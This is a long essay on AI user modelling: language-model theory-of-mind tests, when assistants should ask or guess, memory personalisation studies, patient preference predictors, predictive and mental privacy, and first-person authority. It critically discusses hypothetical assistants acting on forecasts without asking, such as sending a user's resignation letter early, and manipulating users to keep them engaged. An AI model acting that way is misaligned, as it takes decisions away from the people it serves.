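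Block's machine shows that correct replies don't guarantee understanding, but the lookup table it needs is too large for anyone to build. Researchers can examine how a language model reaches its replies, as Holmov and colleagues did when they altered a model's estimate of its user. So Konigsberg gives good reason to look beyond test scores, but he doesn't show that language models lack understanding.

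Dennett accepts that accurate prediction can miss something important about a person. He imagined Martians who could calculate every human movement from physics. They could foresee each motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways. To see that, they would have to recognise what he wanted and believed. A system that predicted the bookkeeper's every keystroke without attributing any mental states to her would be in the same position. But Dennett disagrees with those who think that understanding her takes more than attributing the right beliefs and desires and using those attributions well.

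### Differences that survive the reply

If Dennett is right about beliefs and desires, explanation by reasons no longer separates people from machines. It still separates some user models from others, because a model that only records past behaviour omits the bookkeeper's reasons. A language model can describe the difference between dread of a manager and loyalty to a colleague, and may be able to adjust its advice accordingly. It is less clear whether it can take her loyalty to be good, as Grimm's account seems to require, or only recognise that people call it good. This may make no practical difference to advice about a notice period.

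Reciprocity is a matter of degree. The bookkeeper can correct the assistant, and a system such as SAMI can revise its record and explain the change. But her friend has also told her things and knows that she might judge them. The assistant may have formed dozens of expectations about her from her messages, while she has no comparable knowledge of it and may not know that those expectations exist. Developers could make the relation more equal by having the assistant state the assumptions that affect its advice, but that would not give it troubles of its own for her to understand.

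Answerability is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on accuracy. If the friend misjudges the bookkeeper and talks her into staying, the bookkeeper can blame the friend, and the friend can ask for forgiveness. For Strawson, this includes admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and giving up that attitude for the future. An assistant can write an apology, but its next conversation may start from the same mistaken inference, and the assistant loses nothing if the bookkeeper stops trusting it. The company behind the assistant can answer to her for the mistake, but that does not make the assistant a participant in Strawson's sense. Perfect accuracy would not remove this difference, since the bookkeeper could still ask what the assistant did with its knowledge of her.

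Shared experience matters for some kinds of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word, but she has not had the experience that would let her apply it reliably. In their editorial, Alon and colleagues ask whether theory of mind can be separated from the conditions in which people develop it, including trust, mortality, the risk of ostracism and vulnerability to physical harm. They don't answer the question, but they suggest that perhaps AI should not aim for human-like social intelligence at all.

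Some of those conditions bear directly on the letter. The assistant has never needed a wage or had to face a colleague after letting him down. But a friend who inherited a fortune has never needed a wage either, and may understand the bookkeeper's worry by listening to her. People regularly understand others whose experiences they haven't shared, and a language model has learned from many accounts by people who gave up a job. So the lack of shared experience is a reason to doubt that the assistant knows what the bookkeeper's situation feels like, but weaker evidence that it can't follow her reasons.

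### Theory-of-mind tests of language models

Early tests of language models used the *false-belief task* from child psychology. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new tasks of this kind and reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly on all eight versions of the story, including ones in which the character's belief was true.

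Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could defeat an earlier model. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model predicted that a woman who read the label would expect chocolate. It still predicted this when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. Other researchers moved the tests into dialogue, where speakers come and go and miss parts of the conversation. These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly useful as a warning that a familiar story can make a model look more capable than it is.

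Researchers later tested whether models use the mental states they attribute to people. GPT-5 often failed to do so with Gu and colleagues' stories, but the questions were still about fictional characters.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the use of theory of mind in conversation in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They took GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, and applied techniques that raise scores on story-based tests. One prompt made the model think ahead and reflect before replying, and another made it take the user's perspective. They also trained both models further on examples and used reinforcement learning on Llama only.

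In simulated conversations about tasks such as mathematics, physics, document editing and coding, none of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 83.18% to 83.43% at best. Llama's accuracy on physics fell from 74.76% to 68.21% after training on examples.

Results were better in counselling and emotional support. With either prompt, GPT-4o's average counselling score rose from 7.37 to 7.58, including gains in listening and empathy. A model can also seem more attentive to people while treating them less ethically. After reinforcement learning, Llama's listening score in the counselling test rose from 7.15 to 7.33, but its ethical conduct score fell from 5.85 to 5.50.

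Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to choose a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and discuss it over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from several versions of the same model. Participants hardly agreed about which version was best. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Among the four versions of GPT-4o, the one told to think ahead came first 29.1% of the time and the unmodified one 21.9%. However, the overall differences in ranking could easily be due to chance.

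This study is evidence against assuming that a model with a higher score on a story test will be more helpful to a real user. It is weaker evidence about the value of theory of mind itself, because the techniques changed the replies only slightly. Gong and colleagues suggest that the models may already have been good enough for most of the conversations, or that techniques designed for stories don't suit live exchanges. The participants also judged only which reply they preferred, so the study can't show whether a reply helped with the job crisis a month later. Newer models could give different results.

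In one of the study's examples, a user says only that she took photos at an art gallery. The unmodified model invites her to ask a question, while the modified versions guess what she might want to know. Some users would find such a guess perceptive and others presumptuous, and knowing whether it was right would not settle which reply treated her better.

Tests of this kind can bear on some of the philosophical accounts. If a model has a tacit theory of mind, one principle should affect its predictions in many different stories. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions were only moderately consistent across stories with the same structure, which counts against its having had such a theory. Researchers could test for something like co-cognition by checking whether a model that answers questions about notice periods more accurately also predicts people's reasoning about them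 better. To test whether a model responds to reasons, they could describe three people who will all delay a letter, one from dread, one from loyalty and one from a mistake about her contract, and check whether its advice to each differs.

Predictive success is most relevant to the intentional stance, because Dennett holds that we have found someone's beliefs when attributing them to her predicts what she does. Interactive studies such as Gong and colleagues' can show whether a model adapts to a user's corrections, which matters for second-person accounts. No score can show that the assistant would be answerable to the bookkeeper for misusing what it knows. Evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, such as whether the company records the inference behind the advice, lets her challenge it and accepts responsibility if it was wrong.

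## What detailed models of users make possible

An assistant can be useful to the bookkeeper even if it can't be held accountable to her for its mistakes. If it remembers that her wages arrive on the 28th, she doesn't have to explain the date every time she edits her letter. Small conveniences like this are one reason to build detailed user models, but the strongest reason is to help people who can't say what they need.

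### When to guess and when to ask

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to book a train to her sister's for the weekend. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that she wants to leave on Saturday morning and a 30% chance that she wants to leave on Friday evening. The right train is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 point. Guessing Saturday has an expected value of 7 points (0.7 × 10). Asking her first has a value of 9 (10 − 1), so the assistant should ask.

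In general, the assistant should ask when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is its confidence in its best guess, L is what the user loses if the guess is wrong, and c is what she loses by being asked. If p is 70% and L is 10 points, asking is worthwhile as long as c is less than 3 points.

| Confidence in best guess | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | Ask |
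| 70% | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | Guess |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Guess |

A better user model can change whether an assistant should ask before booking a train. If the assistant knows that the user runs the payroll late on the last Friday of the month, it may become 95% sure that she wants to travel on Saturday, and it should book without asking. But if her sister is having an operation that weekend and the right train is worth 100 points, the assistant should ask. Guessing has an expected value of 95 points, while asking, which subtracts one point, is worth 99.

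Whether the assistant should ask also depends on whether the bookkeeper can undo a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct it. If the bookkeeper would lose 2 points by exchanging a wrong ticket, an assistant that was 70% sure should guess, because she would lose 0.6 points on average (0.3 × 2), less than she would lose by being asked.

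Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a method for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible goal is, simulates possible answers to a question and calculates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question only if the improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty themselves, so the tests don't measure how much questions annoy people.

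The table also shows that when the user knows the answer and can give it, even a complete model of her only saves her from answering questions. An assistant that knew her travel preferences perfectly would earn 10 points, only 1 more than an assistant that knew nothing and asked. Over hundreds of requests those savings could be large, but an overconfident model can leave her worse off than no model at all. If the assistant is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time, it guesses and earns 7 points, while an assistant with no model asks and earns 9. This could easily happen with today's partial models, which often guessed wrong in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations.

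### Evidence that modelling people improves help

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) provides early evidence that a model of people can improve cooperation. The paper starts from the problem that a program that plans for perfect play from its partner can fail badly, because its plan depends on the partner doing the right thing. This problem doesn't arise in competitive games such as chess, where a program that plans for a perfect opponent does even better when the opponent blunders.

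The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Some AI agents trained only with other AI agents, often copies of themselves. Another agent trained with a model that imitated recorded human players. The agents trained only with other AI agents did very well with partners like themselves and much worse with a simulated human. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting beside it while their partner filled the other.

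Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

The human model was crude. It came from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, did not adapt to its partner and predicted the new players much less well than the simulated one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later confirmed that such models don't cover the full range of human play. The model still helped, provided the agent did not rely on it too rigidly. A planning program that treated a slightly wrong human model as exact got stuck in loops. The model also described players in general, so the experiment supports teaching AI assistants how people behave but gives little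 evidence about keeping a profile of each person.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, tested individual profiles by pairing a programming agent with a second agent that inferred the user's goals and preferences and remembered them between sessions. With simulated users who had a history of earlier requests, the pair completed 59.7% of tasks, while a leading agent without the partner completed 18.1%. Professional developers who used the system at work for three weeks found it useful 86% of the time.

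*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to train this ability into the assistant itself. One language model plays a user with a fixed background and a changing mental state, including goals, mood and current concerns. A teacher model, called the Oracle, can read that state and writes a reply suited to it. The student model then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

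In the paper's notation, the student learns q̄(y|x) = E_s[q(y|x, s)], where x is what the student can see, y is the reply and s is the hidden state. The formula averages the Oracle's replies over the states that fit the conversation. Suppose a third request for softer wording comes from fear in 60% of the simulated cases and from guilt in 40%. The student learns to give the two kinds of reply in those proportions. It can't learn to tell fear from guilt unless the conversations differ in some way.

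Wang and colleagues trained three small open models on 8,244 examples. On a test of whether replies respect preferences the user expressed earlier, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.4% to 56.8% and Llama-3.1-8B from 24.5% to 65.4%. OLMo-3-7B gained 26.6 percentage points, but lost 8.2 and 7.0 points on two tests of predicting what story characters believe and do. Training Llama only on questions and answers about users slightly lowered its reply score, to 22.7%, while training it only on dialogues raised the score to 66.0%. A model can therefore get better at answering questions about a person without getting better at helping them. The study reported only benchmark scores and did not test whether real people found the trained assistants more helpful.

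### How users respond to personalised answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 real users judged answers based on their own information. They extracted profiles from their ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked before. The same language model wrote both answers, one with access to relevant memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

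| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, people more often preferred answers with memory when the model was GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, and answers without memory when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. Preferences were also unstable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

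Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while two automated judges chose it 67.2% and 81.1% of the time. A company that relied on such judges would overestimate how much its users benefit from memory.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found similar results with outside annotators, who rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones. The annotators marked about 20% of the personal facts they saw as relevant to a new request, while language models marked 40% to 60%. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for a present for a cat, and the model's stored record that the user likes reunions and lively occasions pushes it towards party ideas.

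Longer use doesn't necessarily make personalisation more valuable. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots for five days of conversations about relationships. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a personal survey, and the third had neither. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which memory had no effect on social and emotional health but made people more likely to see the AI as a friend.

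These results are evidence against the assumption that people want an assistant to use everything it knows about them. They are weaker evidence about requests that depend on a specific fact. In OpenAI's underwater camera example, ChatGPT could not recommend the right part without knowing which camera the user owned. Advice on setting boundaries with a friend may depend less on any single detail, and participants could supply the important details during the conversation.

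### Noticing what people do not say

Asking users questions can replace modelling them only if the assistant knows what to ask. Suppose a father mentions that his daughter's doctor prescribed 5 millilitres of medicine four times a day, and later asks how many teaspoons are in 20 millilitres. He may be about to give her the whole day's dose at once. "About four" is the correct answer, but the assistant has to consider what he might believe to know that it should also ask whether he plans to give it all together.

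The argument from care is that an assistant has to form some view of what is going on in a person's mind to notice confusion, distress or a misunderstanding. A rule against all such modelling would protect people from intrusive guesses, but it would harm the father and his daughter. It would also harm the bookkeeper if she wrongly believed that her contract prevented her from giving notice, because the assistant could not recognise her mistake.

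*MEM-STRESS* (2026) offers limited evidence that people value this kind of attention. It compared two versions of a stress-management chatbot, one with a memory of physiological data from the user's wearable device. People using that version praised its tailored replies far more often and tended to feel more understood. One said that the chatbot didn't need much explanation of how they were feeling. But people can feel understood without being less stressed, and the memory was useful only if the data were accurate.

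An assistant usually needs much less than a lasting profile to care for a user. It can notice the father's mistake from one conversation and store nothing about him. Some signs, however, are visible only against a person's usual behaviour. Three-word replies at four in the morning may mean nothing from someone who always writes that way, but could be worrying from someone who normally writes at length. The assistant therefore has a reason to remember some things about a user, though not everything, and it need not act on every suspicion. A tired user may resent a list of crisis helplines, and another may have chosen a chatbot because it wouldn't ask about her mood. Asking tentatively and letting users turn such attention off would address much of their objection without denying help to everyone else.

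### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

When unconsciousness or severe dementia leaves a patient unable to answer questions, relatives or other surrogates in many countries have to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgement*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no advance directive, a document stating which treatments they want, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Surrogates also have to decide quickly and under emotional strain.

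In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want.

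Many critics think that predicting a patient's preferences from group characteristics disrespects the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises their complaint that treatment should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or social class. Suppose 70% of people with a patient's characteristics would refuse a ventilator. A predictor that used only those characteristics would predict that all of them would refuse, including the 30% who would accept, even if they had clearly told friends so.

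*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised version, often called the P4, a language model trained further on material from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their reply to critics, compares the P4 to a "digital psychological twin". It could reflect the patient's own reasons, but nobody has shown that it would be more accurate. Averaging other people's answers worked better than the digital twins in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, and Di Cursi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from Facebook posts. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a more accurate forecast and one more clearly about the patient.

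Testing the P4 would also be difficult. An unconscious patient can't confirm or correct its forecasts. Researchers can instead compare them with what healthy people say they would want in an imagined illness, but those people might change their minds if they became ill.

Defenders can reply that relatives are poor predictors too. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged patients' wishes in about a third of cases. This is a good reason to let relatives consult a predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor should replace them. A woman may want her husband to decide even if he is likely to guess wrong, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result.

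*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others ought to follow that decision. Even an accurate predictor can help only with the factual question. Doctors still need a reason to follow the prediction and someone with the right to make the decision.

The patient may also never have agreed to this use of her data. She wrote her messages to amuse her friends or argue with her brother, not to settle whether doctors should keep her alive. Relatives also rely on private conversations without formal consent, but she chose to have those conversations with them. The best remedy is to ask people for permission while they can still answer. Someone who can't face writing instructions for every possible illness might still be willing to say which records a predictor may use, who may consult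 it and whether a spouse can overrule it. Without permission, the case for a P4 is much weaker, especially if it needs the patient's private messages.

### Acting for people who can speak

An assistant that can ask the bookkeeper what she wants is less justified in acting on a prediction. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses assistants that predict what people want and do it for them, from replying to emails to choosing a restaurant. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a willing addict, who endorses his craving, and an unwilling one, who doesn't. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict fully owns the action. Schiller and colleagues ask whether a person can own a plan that an assistant predicted accurately and then carried out. If the assistant ordered cigarettes for the smoker who wants to quit, it might correctly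 predict what she would have bought and still act against the preference she endorses.

They also worry that assistants will trap people in their existing preferences. An assistant that scores well when its user behaves predictably may keep offering what she chose before, making it harder for her to discover that she wants something else. Or it may keep her engaged by exploiting how easily her preferences change. They also argue that an assistant that removes uncertainty could take away a person's sense that many futures are open to her.

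The paper is a philosophical analysis and reports no experiments. Its point about openness seems weakest for routine tasks. Few people would feel less free because an assistant correctly predicted which printer paper they use, and someone who no longer has to order paper may have more time for choices she cares about. The point about ownership is much stronger for decisions such as resigning. If the assistant is 99% sure that the bookkeeper will send her resignation letter by Friday and sends it for her on Thursday, she has lost the chance to make the decision herself, even if the forecast was correct.

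The guess-or-ask calculation can include this loss. Dong and colleagues' formula counts only how well the final action suits the user and how much the questions burden her. If making the decision herself is worth a further d points to her, the assistant should ask when (1 − p) × L + d > c. For a train ticket, d may be close to zero, and she may have told the assistant to book whatever it thinks best. For a resignation, d is probably far larger than the burden of a question, so even an assistant with a complete model of her should ask, although it can correctly predict her answer. This reason for asking applies even when the system is certain, unlike the better-known argument that uncertain systems should let people correct them.

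### How much modelling these arguments support

Most of these arguments support modelling a person for a particular task. To book the train, the assistant needs to know when the bookkeeper finishes work and how much a mistake would matter, but not how she votes. The agent built by Carroll, Shah and colleagues improved with a rough model of players in general, and the assistant helping the father needs only his last few messages.

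The best argument for a broader model is that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. An assistant that had kept only what each task required would have forgotten the bookkeeper's remarks about her job by the time she wanted to resign. This is a reason to keep more information, but not to use more of it in every reply. Deng and colleagues' purchase forecasts improved with less but more relevant data, and users liked answers less when the model drew on memories whenever possible. Keeping more also carries risks, because a larger record can reveal more if it leaks and offers more ways to influence the bookkeeper.

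If the user agrees, an assistant could keep a moderately broad record and consult only the parts relevant to her request. If it had discarded a fact it needed, she could usually repeat it in a sentence. A model that could predict her answers on many subjects would help her much only if she could no longer answer for herself. Even then, her doctors would need to know what she thought about pain, dependence and survival, but little else about her life.

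## Whether being modelled can wrong a person

Suppose the company behind the assistant keeps far more information about the bookkeeper than any of her requests needed. It uses this record to build an accurate model of her, including her fear of her manager and what she would do if her sister fell ill, and then drops the project. Nobody reads the model, the assistant doesn't use it to decide anything, and she never learns that it exists. Because the assistant doesn't use it, it isn't a user model in the sense defined earlier. If this model wrongs her, the wrong must lie in the modelling itself.

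Now suppose that her closest friend, after twenty years, can predict her just as well. The friend knows that she will want softer wording and which excuse she will give for not sending the letter. Most people would feel lucky to have such a friend. Anyone who claims that modelling people is wrong in itself therefore has to find a fault in the secret model that the friend doesn't share, and that is difficult.

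### Predicting what someone has not disclosed

The company worked out things that the bookkeeper had never told anyone. The obvious complaint is about privacy, although nobody broke into her files or leaked her secrets. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) gives the example of US retailers that tried to identify pregnant customers. They tracked purchases through loyalty schemes and credit cards, saw who later bought baby products, and looked for early signs in those customers' previous purchases. A new customer who showed the same signs could then receive advertising for expectant parents, although she had told the shop nothing, because the retailers had learned from other customers' records what those signs meant.

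In Mühlhoff's notation, a predictive model P_W takes D_i, ordinary data about a new person i, and returns A_i, an estimate of something she hasn't disclosed. It learns to do this from W, the records of many people for whom that information is known. W can be anonymous and need not include her. In the bookkeeper's case, D_i might be three requests for softer wording, and W is roughly everything the language model learned from other people's writing. As Mühlhoff (2025) points out in *The Ethics of AI*, a minority of consenting users is often enough to train a model that works on everybody else, so she can't protect herself by refusing consent.

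The estimate is usually a set of probabilities, but a decision needs a single answer. A court that sees a 65% chance that a man will reoffend can't both release and imprison him, so it may treat him as if he were certain to reoffend. This step, which Mühlhoff calls crossing the *prediction gap*, denies the man the possibility of being an exception, even though his future conduct is up to him.

Under his 2021 definition, someone violates a person's *predictive privacy* by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be correct, since a false one can lose her a job as easily as a true one. No human has to learn the prediction either, because a system can treat people differently without anyone reading its estimates.

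The secret model doesn't meet this definition, because no decision is based on it. Mühlhoff included that condition for practical purposes and left open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation. In the later book he requires only that the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. He dismisses the question of private guesses without consequences, which most people make every day, as an "idle debate".

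Read literally, the 2021 definition also makes a friend's tactful guess a violation. A friend who has seen several others through pregnancy may notice that the bookkeeper has given up coffee, guess why, and quietly stop offering her wine. The guess is a sensitive prediction made without her knowledge, based on other people's cases, and it affects her evening. Mühlhoff even writes that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, including reasonable ones, which would rule out much ordinary tact.

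The book also offers a more promising definition of predictive privacy, as the level of protection a whole community has against the predictive abilities of large data processors. Suppose psychiatric patients donate voice recordings so that researchers can build a model that detects depression. If nothing prevents it, a company that screens job applicants could buy the model and run it on recorded interviews. Mühlhoff compares such models to guns, which governments restrict before anyone fires them. By this standard, the secret model could matter before anyone uses it, but the friend's knowledge would not, because nobody can copy it or apply it to a million strangers. However, this is an objection to what the company could do with the model, and it would be much weaker if the company had locked the model away where nobody could ever open it.

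*Mental privacy* is the idea that people's thoughts and feelings are theirs to reveal or withhold. Philosophers and lawyers usually discuss it in connection with brain scanners, but a system that infers fear from someone's phrasing raises the same issue. The violation is finding out what is in a person's mind without her permission, even if no decision follows and regardless of whether the evidence came from other people. A wrong guess about her feelings may insult her, but it doesn't violate her mental privacy because it reveals nothing.

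Mental privacy seems to depend more on how someone finds out about a person's mind than on how much they find out. If a user's friend notices from her face at dinner that she is frightened, the friend is doing something people can't help. If the friend had learned the same fact by reading her diary, she would have a serious complaint. A hidden camera in her bedroom would wrong her even if nobody watched the recordings, because it captures something she had kept out of sight. An assistant that secretly models her from the messages she wrote to it doesn't do this. If it picks up her anxiety while editing her letter, it resembles the friend at dinner. A company that combs five years of her searches for signs of anxiety is more like the friend who read the diary, and it can wrong her with one correct inference, without building a complete model.

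### Beliefs about a person

Some philosophers think people can wrong someone just by what they believe about her. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Rima Basu (2019) argues that people care what others believe of them as well as what others say and do, and that the hurt they feel suggests that beliefs can wrong. In Basu's opening example, you are walking back to your table at a conference dinner when another diner takes you for a waiter and asks where his water is. His remark is embarrassing, but you might also object to his belief, which he could have held without saying anything.

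Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, agree that people often feel wronged by beliefs, but are puzzled about how a belief could wrong anyone. Moral considerations don't affect whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for giving it up. And if the evidence already counts against the belief, moral considerations seem to add nothing. Their account draws on Strawson's idea of the participant attitude, which involves treating someone as a partner in a relationship. In that spirit, the bookkeeper could object if she told a friend she was resigning and the friend concluded that she wasn't, on the grounds that people who say so rarely do. She could say that the friend had failed to take her seriously, even if the friend was right about the odds.

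In her dissertation, *Beliefs That Wrong* (2018), Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it, because an unjust society can supply good evidence for morally objectionable beliefs. She is answering an obvious objection, raised by a character called Spencer, who asks how he could wrong anyone by believing what the evidence supports. She also develops this answer in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018).

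The philosopher Georgi Gardiner denies that such cases exist. According to *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a Journal Entries podcast episode about her paper, she argues that racist beliefs always lack support from the evidence or rest on mistakes in statistical reasoning. If most people who look like you in that restaurant work there, the evidence would support the belief that you are probably a waiter, but Jim concluded that you were one. A profile that reads "short of money" contains the same mistake if the evidence supports only a 70% chance. The company could correct it by recording the probability, but some people might still object, just as few would be content to learn that a colleague thought them 70% likely to be a thief.

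The argument that beliefs can wrong a person doesn't require anyone to act, but it does require a believer. A file containing the words "avoids conflict" believes nothing. Even on Dennett's generous view, that anything has beliefs if attributing them reliably predicts its behaviour, the secret model has none, because it does nothing. An assistant in daily use is a harder case. If it has beliefs, it is still unclear whether its relationship with the person it models is the kind in which one party can expect the other to think well of them. If it has none, employees who read its conclusions may come to believe them, and those employees could wrong her.

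Her friend certainly has beliefs about her, and some are probably unflattering. So if beliefs can wrong people, the friend is more likely to wrong her than the secret model is. One unfair belief would be enough to wrong her, while even a complete model of her would not wrong her in this way if every belief in it were fair.

### Deciding and predicting

*First-person authority* is a person's special standing to say what she thinks and to settle what she will do. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that it comes from making up one's own mind, not from having a better view of it. If someone asks a bookkeeper whether she thinks her manager is unfair, she considers how the manager behaves and reaches a verdict. A psychologist might predict that verdict but can't reach it for her.

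Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws a similar distinction about action. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it, perhaps to save her strength. She expects to lose in both cases, but her opponent's skill is evidence that she will lose, while saving her strength is a reason to lose. Other people can also consider whether she will lose, but only she can decide whether to lose.

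A prediction that someone will do something, however well supported, is not a decision to do it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will decide for reasons such as the fresh air, not because you have evidence that you will walk.

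Hieronymi argues that people can make a decision without setting aside a prediction of what they will decide. Philosophers influenced by Kant have often concluded the opposite, treating prediction and decision as if they belonged to separate standpoints. Hieronymi supports her view with a version of the close-friend case. Your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend, so you are sure of it too, but you haven't decided, and you don't yet see the reasons for adopting as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you become more confident that your friend knows you well, and you can make the decision without forgetting the prediction.

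A forecast does displace a decision when you treat your own choice as out of your hands. Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you can only plan around it. The adoption is certain, but it will happen only if you decide on it. If you tell yourself that your friend's forecast has settled the matter, you are treating your choice like the disease and avoiding admitting that you will still be the one who chooses.

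A forecast of someone's behaviour can also give them an excuse for it. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, an example from Marušić's co-author Stephen White. Pierre expects to let a friend's secret slip eventually, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because letting it slip later would do more damage. Hieronymi objects only to the Pierre who wants to impress people, because he acts on the kind of reason he would reject if he could rely on himself. If an assistant told the smoker that she would relapse by Friday anyway and might as well enjoy a cigarette tonight, it would give her the same excuse.

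Other people can take a decision away from her by acting on a forecast before she has made up her mind, as the assistant would if it sent the resignation letter a day early. They can also stop taking her word. Hieronymi credits Moran with the point that what a person tells us isn't well described as evidence. When the bookkeeper says she is leaving in June, she is giving others an assurance they can rely on. If the assistant just adds the sentence to its record and puts the chance of her leaving at 40%, it treats her as a source of data. A friend with the same doubts would normally still help her plan for June.

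None of this happens with the secret model. She never hears its forecast and nobody acts on it, so she decides for herself even if the model is complete. First-person authority is therefore a poor argument against accurate prediction, but a much better one for asking people even when their answers seem predictable. Developers could be tempted to skip asking with today's partial models.

### The right to individual treatment

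If the assistant assumes that the bookkeeper is poor because people who write like her usually are, she may complain that it isn't treating her as an individual. Defendants make the same complaint about software that predicts crime. Renée Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) sets out the reasoning behind such software: the defendant has some feature G, and a proportion x of people with G were later rearrested, so the court should be about x confident that he will be too. The prediction rests on what other people did, however carefully developers clean up the data.

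The problem can't be that the prediction is too general, since software can tailor a sentence to a man's particular features and still leave him worse off as a result. Jorgensen also doubts that predicting someone's behaviour is disrespectful in itself, and objects instead to harming him because of the prediction. She argues that justifying the harm takes confidence that is resilient as well as high, meaning that new information would be unlikely to lower it much. In her view, statistics about other people don't give that kind of confidence by themselves. The invented assistant's estimate that the bookkeeper was ready to resign, for example, wasn't resilient, because a single message from her nearly halved it.

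Jorgensen interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Crimes by some people don't weaken anyone else's claim to be left alone. She would allow the authorities to use a predictor of crime only if people can control it, they know that the authorities use it, and any burden they can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to the same people. Living in a high-crime area doesn't qualify because many residents can't move. Buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be made into explosives, is a better candidate.

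Greater accuracy would not remove Jorgensen's objection. COMPAS, a crime-prediction tool used in several US states, drew on up to 137 features and was right about 68% of the time, less often than a crude rule based on date of birth and number of convictions. But a trait that nobody can change would fail her test even if it predicted crime perfectly.

She ties her interpretation to criminal law, where the state can lock people up, and much of that interpretation doesn't extend to assistants. An assistant that could use only features people control could not adapt its advice to a user's age or native language, even when this would help the user. The secret model and the friend also impose no burden on the bookkeeper.

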